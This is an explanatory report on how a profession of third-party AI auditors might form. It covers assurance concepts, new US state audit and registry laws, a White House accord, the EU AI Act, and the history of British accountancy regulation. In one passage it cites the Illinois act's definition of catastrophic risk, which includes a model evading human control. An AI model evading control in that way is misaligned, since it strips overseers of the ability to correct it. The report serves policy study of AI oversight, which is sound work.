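# Building a Profession of Third-Party AI Auditors When the Law Requires Audits First

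## What is a third-party AI audit, and what makes auditing a profession?

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body gathers evidence about an AI company or its systems, compares it with stated criteria, and signs a conclusion for others to rely on. Financial auditors have long done this with company accounts. The practice is new for AI developers, but legislators are already making it compulsory. Illinois has ordered annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, though setting a date does not ensure that there will be competent auditors by then. Some private bodies train and certify AI auditors, but no licence or compulsory examination yet defines who may carry out these audits, and nobody has settled the standards auditors would follow. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of companies that train the most capable models, described the field of outside assessors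 as nascent, with few organisations and methods that are still changing.

### The parts of an audit

The vocabulary comes from accounting. The international framework for assurance work sets it out in full, and appears in the same handbook as *A Framework for Audit Quality*, by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Financial auditors in many countries follow the IAASB's standards. Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives its readers. It requires three parties: the company responsible for what is being examined, the auditor, and the users of the report. It also requires a subject, suitable criteria, enough evidence of the right kind, and a written conclusion.

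Suppose a developer publicly promises to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. In an audit of that promise, the developer is the responsible company, the subject is what it did over the past year, and the audit's users might be a state regulator, an insurer and a hospital considering buying the model.

Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the evidence. The promise leaves open whether a minor update counts as a model, whether "release" includes giving the model to the company's own engineers, which tests are required, and whether a test that finished an hour before launch would count. The IAASB wants criteria that are relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors would reach similar results, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Someone must therefore turn the promise into a checkable rule,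 perhaps that for every version offered outside the company, staff completed four named tests and an executive reviewed the results at least a week before launch. It matters who writes that rule, because a developer that sets itself a narrow one can pass an honest audit.

Next the auditor collects evidence. A careful auditor first builds an independent list of releases from announcements and server logs, because the developer's own list might leave out the versions that nobody tested. The auditor then checks the test records and their timestamps, and may rerun some of the tests. As a rule of thumb, the IAASB framework ranks evidence from outside the company above evidence from inside it, direct observation above asking, and documents above recollection. By this ranking, an engineer's remark that "we always test" is about the weakest evidence available.

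Auditors usually check only a sample, which can miss problems. If a developer released 40 versions and skipped the tests on two, an auditor who checks 10 at random will miss both about 56% of the time. Checking 30 lowers that to about 6%, but takes three times the work. How much checking is enough depends partly on how likely a lapse was to begin with, and on whether the developer's own release procedure would have caught it.

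If the auditor finds the two untested versions, the auditor must decide whether the lapse is material, meaning that it could reasonably influence what the users decide. If it is, the auditor signs a qualified conclusion (the developer kept its promise except in these cases) or, if the problem is pervasive, an adverse one. The auditor also cannot give a clean conclusion if the developer withholds logs that the auditor needs. Even a clean conclusion would cover only the year examined, and the hospital would learn from it that the developer ran its tests, but not that the models are safe.

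An auditor's conclusion can give either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor words the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects". Limited assurance rests on less work, and the auditor reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a breach. It can range from just above trivial to just below reasonable assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate four-level scale for AI.

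Starting with limited assurance helps a young field less than one might hope. It takes less work than reasonable assurance, but the auditor still needs a usable rule to check against. Under the IAASB framework, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and an auditor who cannot get enough evidence for the stronger conclusion may not switch to the weaker one for that reason.

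### What an audit is not

People who work in AI use the word "audit" loosely. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts in AI assurance. Several with a background in fields such as finance insisted that "audit" carries regulatory weight and needs a precise meaning, while others found it a useful shorthand for explaining their services to clients. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) argues that vague terms let companies practise "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks.

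An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help a user write malware. It may supply evidence for an audit, but it can be useful even if nobody sets a pass mark or signs a conclusion. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release, and according to Brundage and colleagues, the developers then fixed safety problems the testers found. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, to include measuring organisations as well as models, and call checking a specific claim "verification". In their scheme, a frontier AI audit does both, with deep access to information the company keeps private.

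*Conformity assessment*, a guide from the international standards organisation ISO, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A certifier will often carry out an audit first, but the certificate only confirms that the requirements are met, whereas an audit report can include reservations. In a British survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they reach the market.

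A government inspector acts for the state, typically with legal power to enter premises and demand records, and a bad finding can lead to an order or a fine. A private auditor has whatever access a contract or statute provides, and produces an opinion. The European Union's notified bodies fall between the two. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a notified body as an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess whether products comply with the law.

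American proposals draw on all of these approaches, so two bills that both provide for "independent assessment" may have very little in common. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, lists audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify AI models against specific claims, a single testing body, and government approval before release.

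"Third-party" also has more than one meaning. In the strict usage that Groves and colleagues adopt, a third-party reviewer has no contract with the company under review, and an auditor with such a contract is a second party. This definition excludes ordinary financial auditors, whom the audited company hires and pays. The IAASB framework allows the responsible company to hire the auditor, and Groves and colleagues concede that the distinction between second and third parties is blurry in practice. The looser usage includes auditors paid by the company they audit, so their independence has to come from professional duties and outside supervision.

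### From occupation to profession

Groves and colleagues, drawing on a 1964 article by Harold Wilensky, list what distinguishes a profession from other skilled work: a full-time workforce, associations, specialised education, codes of conduct, and legal safeguards such as certification or licensure. Auditors particularly need these features because the people relying on an audit often can't check it themselves. The hospital in the example cannot repeat the auditor's work and will probably never see the evidence, so it has to rely on the auditor's signature, which is only as trustworthy as these features make it.

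A profession first needs controlled entry, which means that somebody checks a person's competence before they may sign an audit. In financial auditing, a public authority often keeps a register of approved firms and individuals and can revoke a licence. The check is harder to design for AI audits. The interviewees in *Going pro?* wanted technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but doubted that one person would have all three in depth. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by having a lead partner who brings in actuaries or property valuers as the job requires, makes sure that the team as a whole is competent, and keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion. An AI audit could work in the same way, with one qualified signatory and a team of security engineers, model testers and lawyers. The firm's competence would then need checking as well as that of individuals.

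Common standards help two auditors with the same evidence reach similar conclusions, and let outsiders tell careful work from careless work. Independence duties cover both the auditor's state of mind and how the auditor's position appears to others, so an honest auditor who owns shares in the developer still fails on appearance. Discipline requires a body that investigates complaints and can impose penalties short of expulsion, such as fines and compulsory retraining. Discipline also depends heavily on standards, because an audit involves so much judgement that failure is hard to define without clear criteria. Liability means that an auditor may have to compensate people who relied on a wrong report, depending on the case and the jurisdiction.

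AI auditing has parts of this. Britain has gone further than most countries in planning for the profession, but *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, found no agreed competency framework, clear career path or professional body there.

### Registration, certification, licensing and accreditation

Four kinds of official or semi-official recognition come up often in proposals for AI auditors. They differ in who holds them and what happens to people without them.

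| Form | Who holds it | What it tells an outsider | Can others still do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A person or firm | The name is on a public list | Yes, unless a law makes listing compulsory |
| Certification | A person (the word also applies to products and processes) | The holder passed a test of competence | Yes, but without the title |
| Licensing | A person or firm | The holder has legal permission to practise | No |
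| Accreditation | An organisation | A recognised body found it competent to audit, test or certify | Yes, unless a law or a customer insists on it |

The meaning of "registration" varies. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reserves the term for a regulated authority's judgement that a person meets professional standards, which is a stronger requirement than appearing on a list.

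Some organisations, including BABL AI and ForHumanity, already train and certify AI auditors. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that some certificates "just look nice" while others reflect real capability, and that it is hard to know which are which. The UK government reached much the same view in its roadmap, adding that none of the existing certificates came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

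Accreditation is meant to solve that problem by assessing the auditors. A company that wants to show it manages AI responsibly can hire a certification body, which audits it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and issues a certificate. A national accreditation service assesses the certification body against a different standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. UKAS, which the UK government recognises as the national accreditor, is developing this kind of accreditation, and agreements between countries allow one to accept another's results. But this accreditation covers audits of management systems, not the quality of a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues recommend a dedicated accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with tiers and specialist endorsements.

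### Why each part waits for the others

The UK government's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms mostly train AI auditors in-house, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use, and that newcomers have no clear route in. People train for jobs they expect to exist, but someone considering two years of retraining has to guess whether anyone will be hiring at the end of it, and course providers have to guess what to teach.

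Standards would establish what to teach auditors, but standards develop from practice. Financial standard-setters revise their rules after auditors have used them, drawing on inspectors' findings over years. AI has no comparable body of finished audits to learn from, and the systems being audited keep changing. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with some autonomy, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. The UK government worries that certifying assurance processes now would imply a consensus that does not exist.

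Lawmakers are holding back because the field lacks standards and qualified people. The British roadmap said that setting up a regulated professional body immediately might be premature, and called instead for a consortium. The consortium launched in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. In its first year, it is due to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from clients. A certification scheme may follow.

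That order of work makes sense if demand will grow on its own in the meantime, but the evidence for this is mixed. techUK reports that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask for assurance, though its members include firms that sell it. Groves and colleagues cite a finding by British regulators that demand for third-party AI assurance has lagged behind supply. The UK government counts 524 companies and about 12,500 workers in AI assurance of all kinds, so there are plenty of sellers. The shortage is of people whom a regulator could identify as competent to audit a frontier developer, and firms seem unlikely to train many of them before someone is required to pay for the work.

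One auditor interviewed for *Going pro?*, a study published in July 2025, proposed breaking the circle with mandatory annual audits in 2027, which "would give us a couple of years to build up the ecosystem". The auditor works on certifying other auditors and stands to gain from such a law, which is some reason to discount their confidence, though not to dismiss the argument. Other interviewees feared that inadequate standards, even as a stopgap, would make assurance a symbolic exercise and discredit the profession before it had formed. Illinois legislators, with their 2028 deadline, have taken the first view.

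## Which laws now call for AI audits, and whom do they allow to audit?

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois requirement into law on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), singles out the annual audit as a step neither state had taken. California followed two months later with two laws that regulate people who audit AI systems but don't require any company to hire an auditor.

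### Illinois requires an audit and says little about the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315, or SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to be audited. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with their affiliates. A start-up with little revenue that trains an equally large model must publish some basic facts about it but does not need an auditor.

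The audit covers compliance with one section of the act, which mainly requires developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The audit does not cover discrimination, privacy, or the duty to report safety incidents, which is in a different section, although Levi and colleagues summarise the audit as covering the act's obligations in general.

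The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. For most of these, the developer must describe its approach, but the act sets no minimum. The auditor will therefore mostly check the developer's conduct against its own document, so a company can make its audit easier by promising less. An auditor who thinks a threshold is far too high has no clear place to say so, because the act calls for recommendations on how to ensure compliance.

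As written, the act gives auditors fairly broad access. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. But the developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. Some of these rules are sensible, since an auditor's laptop holding details of unreleased models would be an attractive target. They could also leave the auditor with few records to support the audit's conclusion if anyone challenges it later.

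The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", and explain any material deviation and the reason for it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff the responsibility and authority to implement them. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the methods used and the information reviewed. A lead auditor then signs to certify the results. The act doesn't specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both report substantial compliance.

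Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the act allows the same redactions there, so the people enforcing the law may have to rely on a redacted copy.

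### The Illinois test of competence

The act sets out who may audit in one sentence, which requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit".

In American accounting, the first phrase is the technical term for the rules on auditing financial statements. The act doesn't define it or name a body whose standards would count for AI. An auditor could borrow general practices from financial auditing, such as planning the work and documenting the evidence, but those standards don't explain how to judge whether a developer tested a model properly for dangerous biological knowledge.

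The one clarification of the second phrase is that competence includes experience hiring technical experts in frontier model safety. This requirement applies to the firm, which can meet it through contractors, and the lead auditor needs no particular qualification.

Suppose a developer receives three bids in 2028. The first is from a large accounting firm that has used two contractors with a background in model safety. It knows auditing standards and has some experience of hiring experts, so it probably qualifies. The second is from a non-profit laboratory whose staff have tested frontier models for years but have never signed an audit conclusion. It has the expertise, but would need to show that it can work to auditing standards. The third is from a company that former safety researchers founded a month ago, and it is unclear whether a month of employing experts counts as experience. The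 developer is the first to judge whether each bidder qualifies, because the act does not assign a state body to examine, approve or list auditors. The act's other restrictions concern financial ties and fees that depend on the result.

Levi and colleagues explain that only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have a third party perform the required audit is a violation. If a developer chose a bad auditor, the attorney general could presumably argue afterwards that an incompetent audit doesn't meet the requirement. The developer would pay the penalty, and the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the audit duty covers.

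The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The Illinois requirement to have a framework begins on the same January day. An auditor hired then would have no record of compliance to examine, so the first useful audits will probably cover 2028 and produce reports late that year or early in 2029. The act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, which would create some demand for auditors earlier.

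### California regulates the auditor and requires no audit

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 became law together on 9 September 2026. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let outside panels test and certify AI products from companies that chose to take part. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the non-profit Fathom backed that version, which stalled in 2025, and then planned a revised bill that would change the legal protection companies gained by taking part. In June 2026, Jerry McNerney, the senator behind SB 813, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind AB 1405, announced that they would amend their bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

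SB 813 creates an official designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs, and procedures for suspending or removing them. Companies, academic institutions and non-profits can apply. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use.

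When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable ways to measure them, and whether it has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise. It must also consider how the applicant manages conflicts of interest and stays independent. These requirements are still quite vague, but a public body has the job of making them more precise. The agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and consider existing standards from auditing and other bodies. It must publish the criteria and review them regularly. Illinois has no equivalent process for defining "demonstrated competence".

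The benefit to an IVO is less clear. The law expressly allows developers to operate in California without hiring one or undergoing an audit. A good audit also does not protect a company from being sued. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, a court may treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive. Designation could still help an auditor win clients, particularly developers who need to show Illinois that they chose a competent auditor.

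AB 1405 covers more auditors and requires less of them before they start. The enacted text, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An earlier version would have required auditors to register from January 2027, so the final law gives them and the agency two more years.

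To register, an auditor provides:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure that refers to any standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods.

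AB 1405 requires auditors to register but does not test their competence at entry. There is no examination, and an auditor with no certifications can leave that part blank. The agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. SB 813 does assess competence, but auditors can practise without its designation. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported both California bills, therefore overstates their effect when it says they create a licensing process for IVOs.

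Most of AB 1405's requirements apply once an auditor is on the registry. An audit team must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, which allows for the mixed teams that practitioners told Groves and colleagues they wanted. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Their reports must disclose anything in scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they received. The law also has rules on independence and a separate route for licensed accountants. The agency can investigate auditors that break the rules and remove them from the registry, after giving them a chance to fix or contest the problem. It may also adopt further professional standards on competence, so it could make the registry more selective later without a new law.

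How much audit work the registry will govern is unclear. A covered AI audit is one that assesses the internal controls or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". California already requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework but doesn't require an audit of it, so an audit done purely for Illinois might fall outside the registry. But a developer will probably use many of the same controls to comply with both states' laws. An auditor who examines them could easily end up assessing compliance with California law too, so a cautious auditor would register.

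That auditor would then have to keep the documents supporting its results for at least ten years, but the Illinois act lets developers restrict what an auditor copies, retains or removes. The auditor can probably reconcile the two, perhaps by storing the working papers securely at the developer's offices, but will need to agree on this in the contract before starting.

### Virginia studies the question first

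Virginia has ordered a study but has not required audits or created a registry. Its governor approved House Bill 797 on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The law, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether the state should develop a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). These would assess whether AI models or applications meet standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, so the study isn't limited to frontier developers. The commission must examine existing standards for reducing risk, methods for checking whether they work, other states' approaches, and the cost.

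The commission must evaluate the feasibility and impact of a framework, and it could conclude that one is a bad idea. The Transparency Coalition, though, describes the commission's task as recommending legislation to license auditors, and thinks legislators should be considering a licensing bill in early 2027 if the law works as intended. For now, Virginia has no test of competence, and anyone may offer AI audits there.

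### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The earliest deadline for hiring auditors comes from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have four layers: internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees everyone involved.

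The accord creates no legal duty. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Trump called it "morally binding". They also quoted a line in the accord that leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law over time.

The agreement had no dates at first. Members of the administration's AI task force then met the six signatories on 3 December (SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns). According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says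 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies will thus be choosing auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. This timing could help, since an experienced auditor could spot standards that are too vague to check. But an auditor who helps to write the standards may later have to judge whether the company complies with rules that are partly the auditor's own work. The published commitments also contain no test of auditors' competence. Because they allow an "evaluator" instead of an "auditor", a company could perhaps satisfy the accord by hiring a laboratory to test its models, without anyone signing a conclusion about its controls.

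In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put forward a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, shortly after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. The draft builds on the Illinois audit and would dramatically expand it, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* links the draft to debates over the safety of frontier models and over whether federal law should override state law. A federal statute could extend the Illinois audit nationwide or displace it, depending on the final wording.

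Trahan has also proposed a FRONTIER Act. Neither measure is law, so developers can't yet count on a federal statute to replace the Illinois audit.

Illinois lets a developer comply with the state act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, covering both catastrophic risk assessment and safety incident reporting. The White House accord does not appear to qualify, because it is voluntary and its commitments don't include an audit of incident reporting.

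### Europe approves the assessors, but few AI systems need them

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements, before selling it. For some systems, a notified body must carry out the assessment. Member states, not developers, decide which organizations are competent to do this and designate them as notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the providers it assesses and have staff with knowledge and experience of the relevant kinds of AI system.

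Most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk don't need a notified body. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit, and providers assess themselves in all of them except biometrics. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, can check its own compliance and put the product on the market. A provider of a biometric system, such as remote facial recognition, may also assess itself if it has fully applied the European standards written to support the act. It needs an outside assessment if those standards don't exist yet or if it follows them only in part.

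AI can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product that already needs outside assessment under other European laws, such as diagnostic software that counts as a medical device. The product's assessor checks the AI requirements in the same procedure. So most of the outside assessments that the act requires will involve particular products and assessors who know them.

These requirements don't apply to a frontier developer's general-purpose models as such. The EU AI Act covers those models in a separate chapter, which the European Commission enforces without notified bodies. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 commit to external evaluation of the models that pose the greatest risks, with some exceptions. One exception covers developers that searched early enough but couldn't find a suitably qualified evaluator. The Illinois act has no similar exception.

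The EU also planned to have assessors before it needed them. Its rules on designating notified bodies applied from August 2025, a year before the duties for the eight listed areas were originally due. But the standards that assessors needed to assess against fell behind schedule, as did some national authorities. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

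### The dates on one timeline

| Date | Law or agreement | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | White House accord | Six companies hire external auditors and form internal teams |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois act | The act takes effect; large developers file disclosure statements |
| 31 January 2027 | White House accord | Companies have minimum internal standards for their controls; board committees aim to meet |
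| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | Latest start for the listed high-risk uses under the Commission's 2025 proposal |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois act | Frameworks and annual audits become compulsory |
| 1 January 2028 | California SB 813 | Deadline for the criteria for designating IVOs |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | Latest start for AI in regulated products under the same proposal |
| 1 January 2029 | California AB 1405 | The registry opens and unregistered practice becomes illegal |
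| 1 January 2029 | Illinois act | State officials' first annual report, including any recommended changes to the act |

California's deadline for publishing its criteria is the day Illinois audits become compulsory, and the agency would still need to receive and assess applications after that. Unless it acts well ahead of schedule, developers will choose their first Illinois auditors without a list of designated IVOs. They will also be choosing a year before the California registry has to open.

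By 2028, the auditors that the six companies hire this December will have had a year inside frontier developers. The only evidence of competence that the Illinois act mentions is experience of hiring technical experts. Developers will therefore find it easy to justify choosing the same auditors again. The first people to audit frontier developers under a legal mandate may be those the developers picked in a few weeks at the end of 2026, before any public body had published criteria for the job.

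## How did accountants and boiler inspectors become recognised professions?

Illinois has ordered audits without settling who is qualified to perform them, as Britain once did. The British Parliament made company audits compulsory in 1844 but did not require the auditors to be qualified accountants until 1947. American boiler inspection developed in nearly the opposite order. Insurance companies employed inspectors from the 1860s, and state officials only set out to agree on common examinations for them in 1919.

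### Britain required audits a century before qualifications

Before 1844, a British business that wanted to become a corporation needed a royal charter or its own act of Parliament. Many promoters set up unincorporated companies instead, and complaints of fraud led to a select committee under William Gladstone and then to the Joint Stock Companies Act 1844. The Act let companies incorporate by registering and required them to have their accounts audited. According to *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper from a British government inquiry into the audit market, the auditors' duties were broadly similar to today's. Auditors could inspect the books at any reasonable time and call on the company's staff for help. They had 14 days to confirm the accounts or explain why they would not, and the company had to send the auditors' report to every shareholder.

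The act did not require auditors to know anything about accounting. Shareholders chose at least one of them, but this did not ensure that auditors were competent or independent, and the audit rules proved ineffective. Another problem was that some companies registered provisionally, never completed the process, and presented themselves to investors as if they had the full backing of the law.

Parliament did set a qualification in 1845 for auditors of companies created by their own acts of Parliament, such as railways. The *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* (Irish Statute Book) normally required an auditor to own at least one share in the company. Today a shareholding would disqualify an auditor, but in the 1840s the auditor was an owner checking on the managers for the other owners. The act also let these amateurs hire accountants at the company's expense. Illinois's test of competence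 similarly counts experience of hiring technical experts.

In 1856 Parliament abandoned compulsory audits. Robert Lowe, the minister responsible, did not want "to throw the slightest obstacle" in the way of new limited companies. He moved the audit rules into a set of model articles that a company could adopt, change or ignore. The model rules were better than the compulsory ones because they required auditors to report to the shareholders instead of the directors and to give an opinion on whether the balance sheet was "full and fair". The government could still send in inspectors under the Irish Statute Book's *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856*, but only if a fifth of the shareholders asked.

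The first mandate lasted 12 years and probably did little to create the accounting profession. Accountants in Edinburgh and Glasgow founded societies in 1853, and the Edinburgh society obtained a royal charter the next year. Its successor, ICAS, still operates under that charter. According to a timeline from ICAEW, the equivalent institute for England and Wales, the profession's early growth came mainly from bankruptcies and company liquidations. The Companies Act of 1862 created so much liquidation work that it became known as the "accountants' friend". Accountants therefore had a source of income and a reason to organise that did not depend on audits.

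The English societies began in the 1870s. The London institute started examining candidates by interview in 1871 but would not admit accountants from outside the capital. Some of those it excluded founded a rival society in January 1872, and the institute began admitting accountants from the rest of the country that year. In 1880 a royal charter merged the main English societies into ICAEW and made all their existing members eligible to join. The earliest disciplinary case in ICAEW's timeline is from 1881, when it censured a member for advertising for liquidation work, not for a bad audit. ICAEW made its entrance examinations harder in 1884, and a year later accountants who could not get in founded another society.

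Control over entry also kept out competent people. ICAEW refused Mary Harris Smith, a practising accountant, in 1891 because she was a woman, and admitted her in 1920, only after Parliament had made the ban illegal.

### The bank that had declined an audit

In June 1878 the City of Glasgow Bank reported equity of about £1.5 million and a healthy dividend. It closed in October. Button, Knott and colleagues recount in *Desperate adventurers and men of straw* that accountants then found it owed £5.2 million more than it owned. Four borrowers accounted for three quarters of its loans, and managers had falsified the accounts to hide the losses. The shareholders had unlimited liability, so the liquidators demanded £500 per share from them, and then another £2,250. Only a third could pay the first demand in full. Seven of the bank's directors and managers went to prison.

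The bank had registered under the 1862 act but ignored the act's model audit rules. A Scottish MP called M'Laren told the House of Commons this in April 1879, when he proposed a bill requiring Scottish banks to be audited. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he added that other banks had sent an accountant to examine the bank's books before deciding whether to rescue it, and that the accountant had needed only two days to find the whole affair "utterly rotten".

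This is good evidence against leaving audits optional, because a company with something to hide can decline one. It's weaker evidence that a routine audit would have exposed the fraud. The other banks wanted to know whether their money would be safe, and Button and colleagues note that some bankers had been worried about City of Glasgow since 1871. An ordinary auditor might only have compared the balance sheet with the ledgers, which valued the collateral for the four biggest debts at figures the borrowers themselves had apparently supplied.

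The Home Secretary, Assheton Cross, accepted that banks should have audits but thought M'Laren's version would be worse than useless, because it would make auditors certify things that only the directors could know, such as customers' creditworthiness. Shareholders would then rely on a certificate that the auditor had little basis for giving. Another member, Joseph M'Kenna, predicted that auditors would sign the printed form "as a matter of course". Both objections apply fairly directly to AI. An auditor who certifies that a developer's models are safe might be vouching for more than anyone outside the company, or perhaps inside it, can know.

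The other banks began hiring external auditors to reassure their shareholders before the Companies Act 1879 made bank audits compulsory.

### What the early auditors did and what they missed

Victorian auditors disagreed about what an audit was. An 1892 textbook, quoted in *Auditing*, Maltby and Chandler's survey of research on auditing history, reports that some auditors claimed their duty ended with comparing the balance sheet to the books, while others wanted to trace every transaction to its source. Some also gave advice. Between 1876 and 1900, auditors' reports to the pottery firm Mintons often included detailed recommendations on production.

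The courts set the first general standard for how careful auditors had to be. In 1896 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Kingston Cotton Mill's auditors had not been negligent in accepting the manager's false figures for the mill's stock. One judge said that it was "no part of an auditor's duty to take stock", and another described the auditor as "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", who may trust the company's staff until something looks suspicious. This standard let auditors rely on management for the stock figure, one of the easiest to inflate.

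Amateur auditors sometimes did well. In the cotton mills around Oldham, shareholders audited the accounts themselves, and Maltby and Chandler cite research that found the resulting information accurate. These mills kept simple cash accounts, discussed them at quarterly meetings, and had local owners who followed the business closely. These conditions gave amateurs a much better chance than they would have had at a bank with loans in Australia and India.

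By 1886 most of the larger companies had stopped using amateur auditors. Anderson and Edwards examined the audit arrangements of companies quoted on the stock exchange that year and found that professionally qualified accountants, especially chartered accountants, already dominated the work. No general law required these companies to have an audit, let alone a qualified auditor. When Parliament made audits compulsory again for most companies in 1900, it could rely on an established profession that had not existed when it passed the 1844 act.

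The 1900 act still set no qualification. A government committee considered adding one in 1918 but decided against it because it had "not traced any mischief which requires remedy". Earlier, a 1903 tax law had given special rights to members of "an incorporated body of accountants" without saying which bodies counted, and ICAEW says this led to a proliferation of new bodies. A law that accepts certificates in AI auditing without checking who issues them could have the same effect.

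A scandal then helped to change the rules. In 1931 the Royal Mail Steam Packet case drew attention to companies that topped up their profits from secret reserves without telling shareholders. Parliament dealt with the practice in the *Companies Act 1947*, which followed a review by the Cohen Committee. The act also required auditors to belong to a body of accountants recognised by the Board of Trade, a government department, or to be authorised individually by the department. The department could authorise people who had equivalent foreign qualifications, had learned the work as employees of a qualified accountant, or had practised as accountants before the act. The *Companies Act 1948* set the cut-off for the last group at 6 August 1947. Many small private companies remained exempt.

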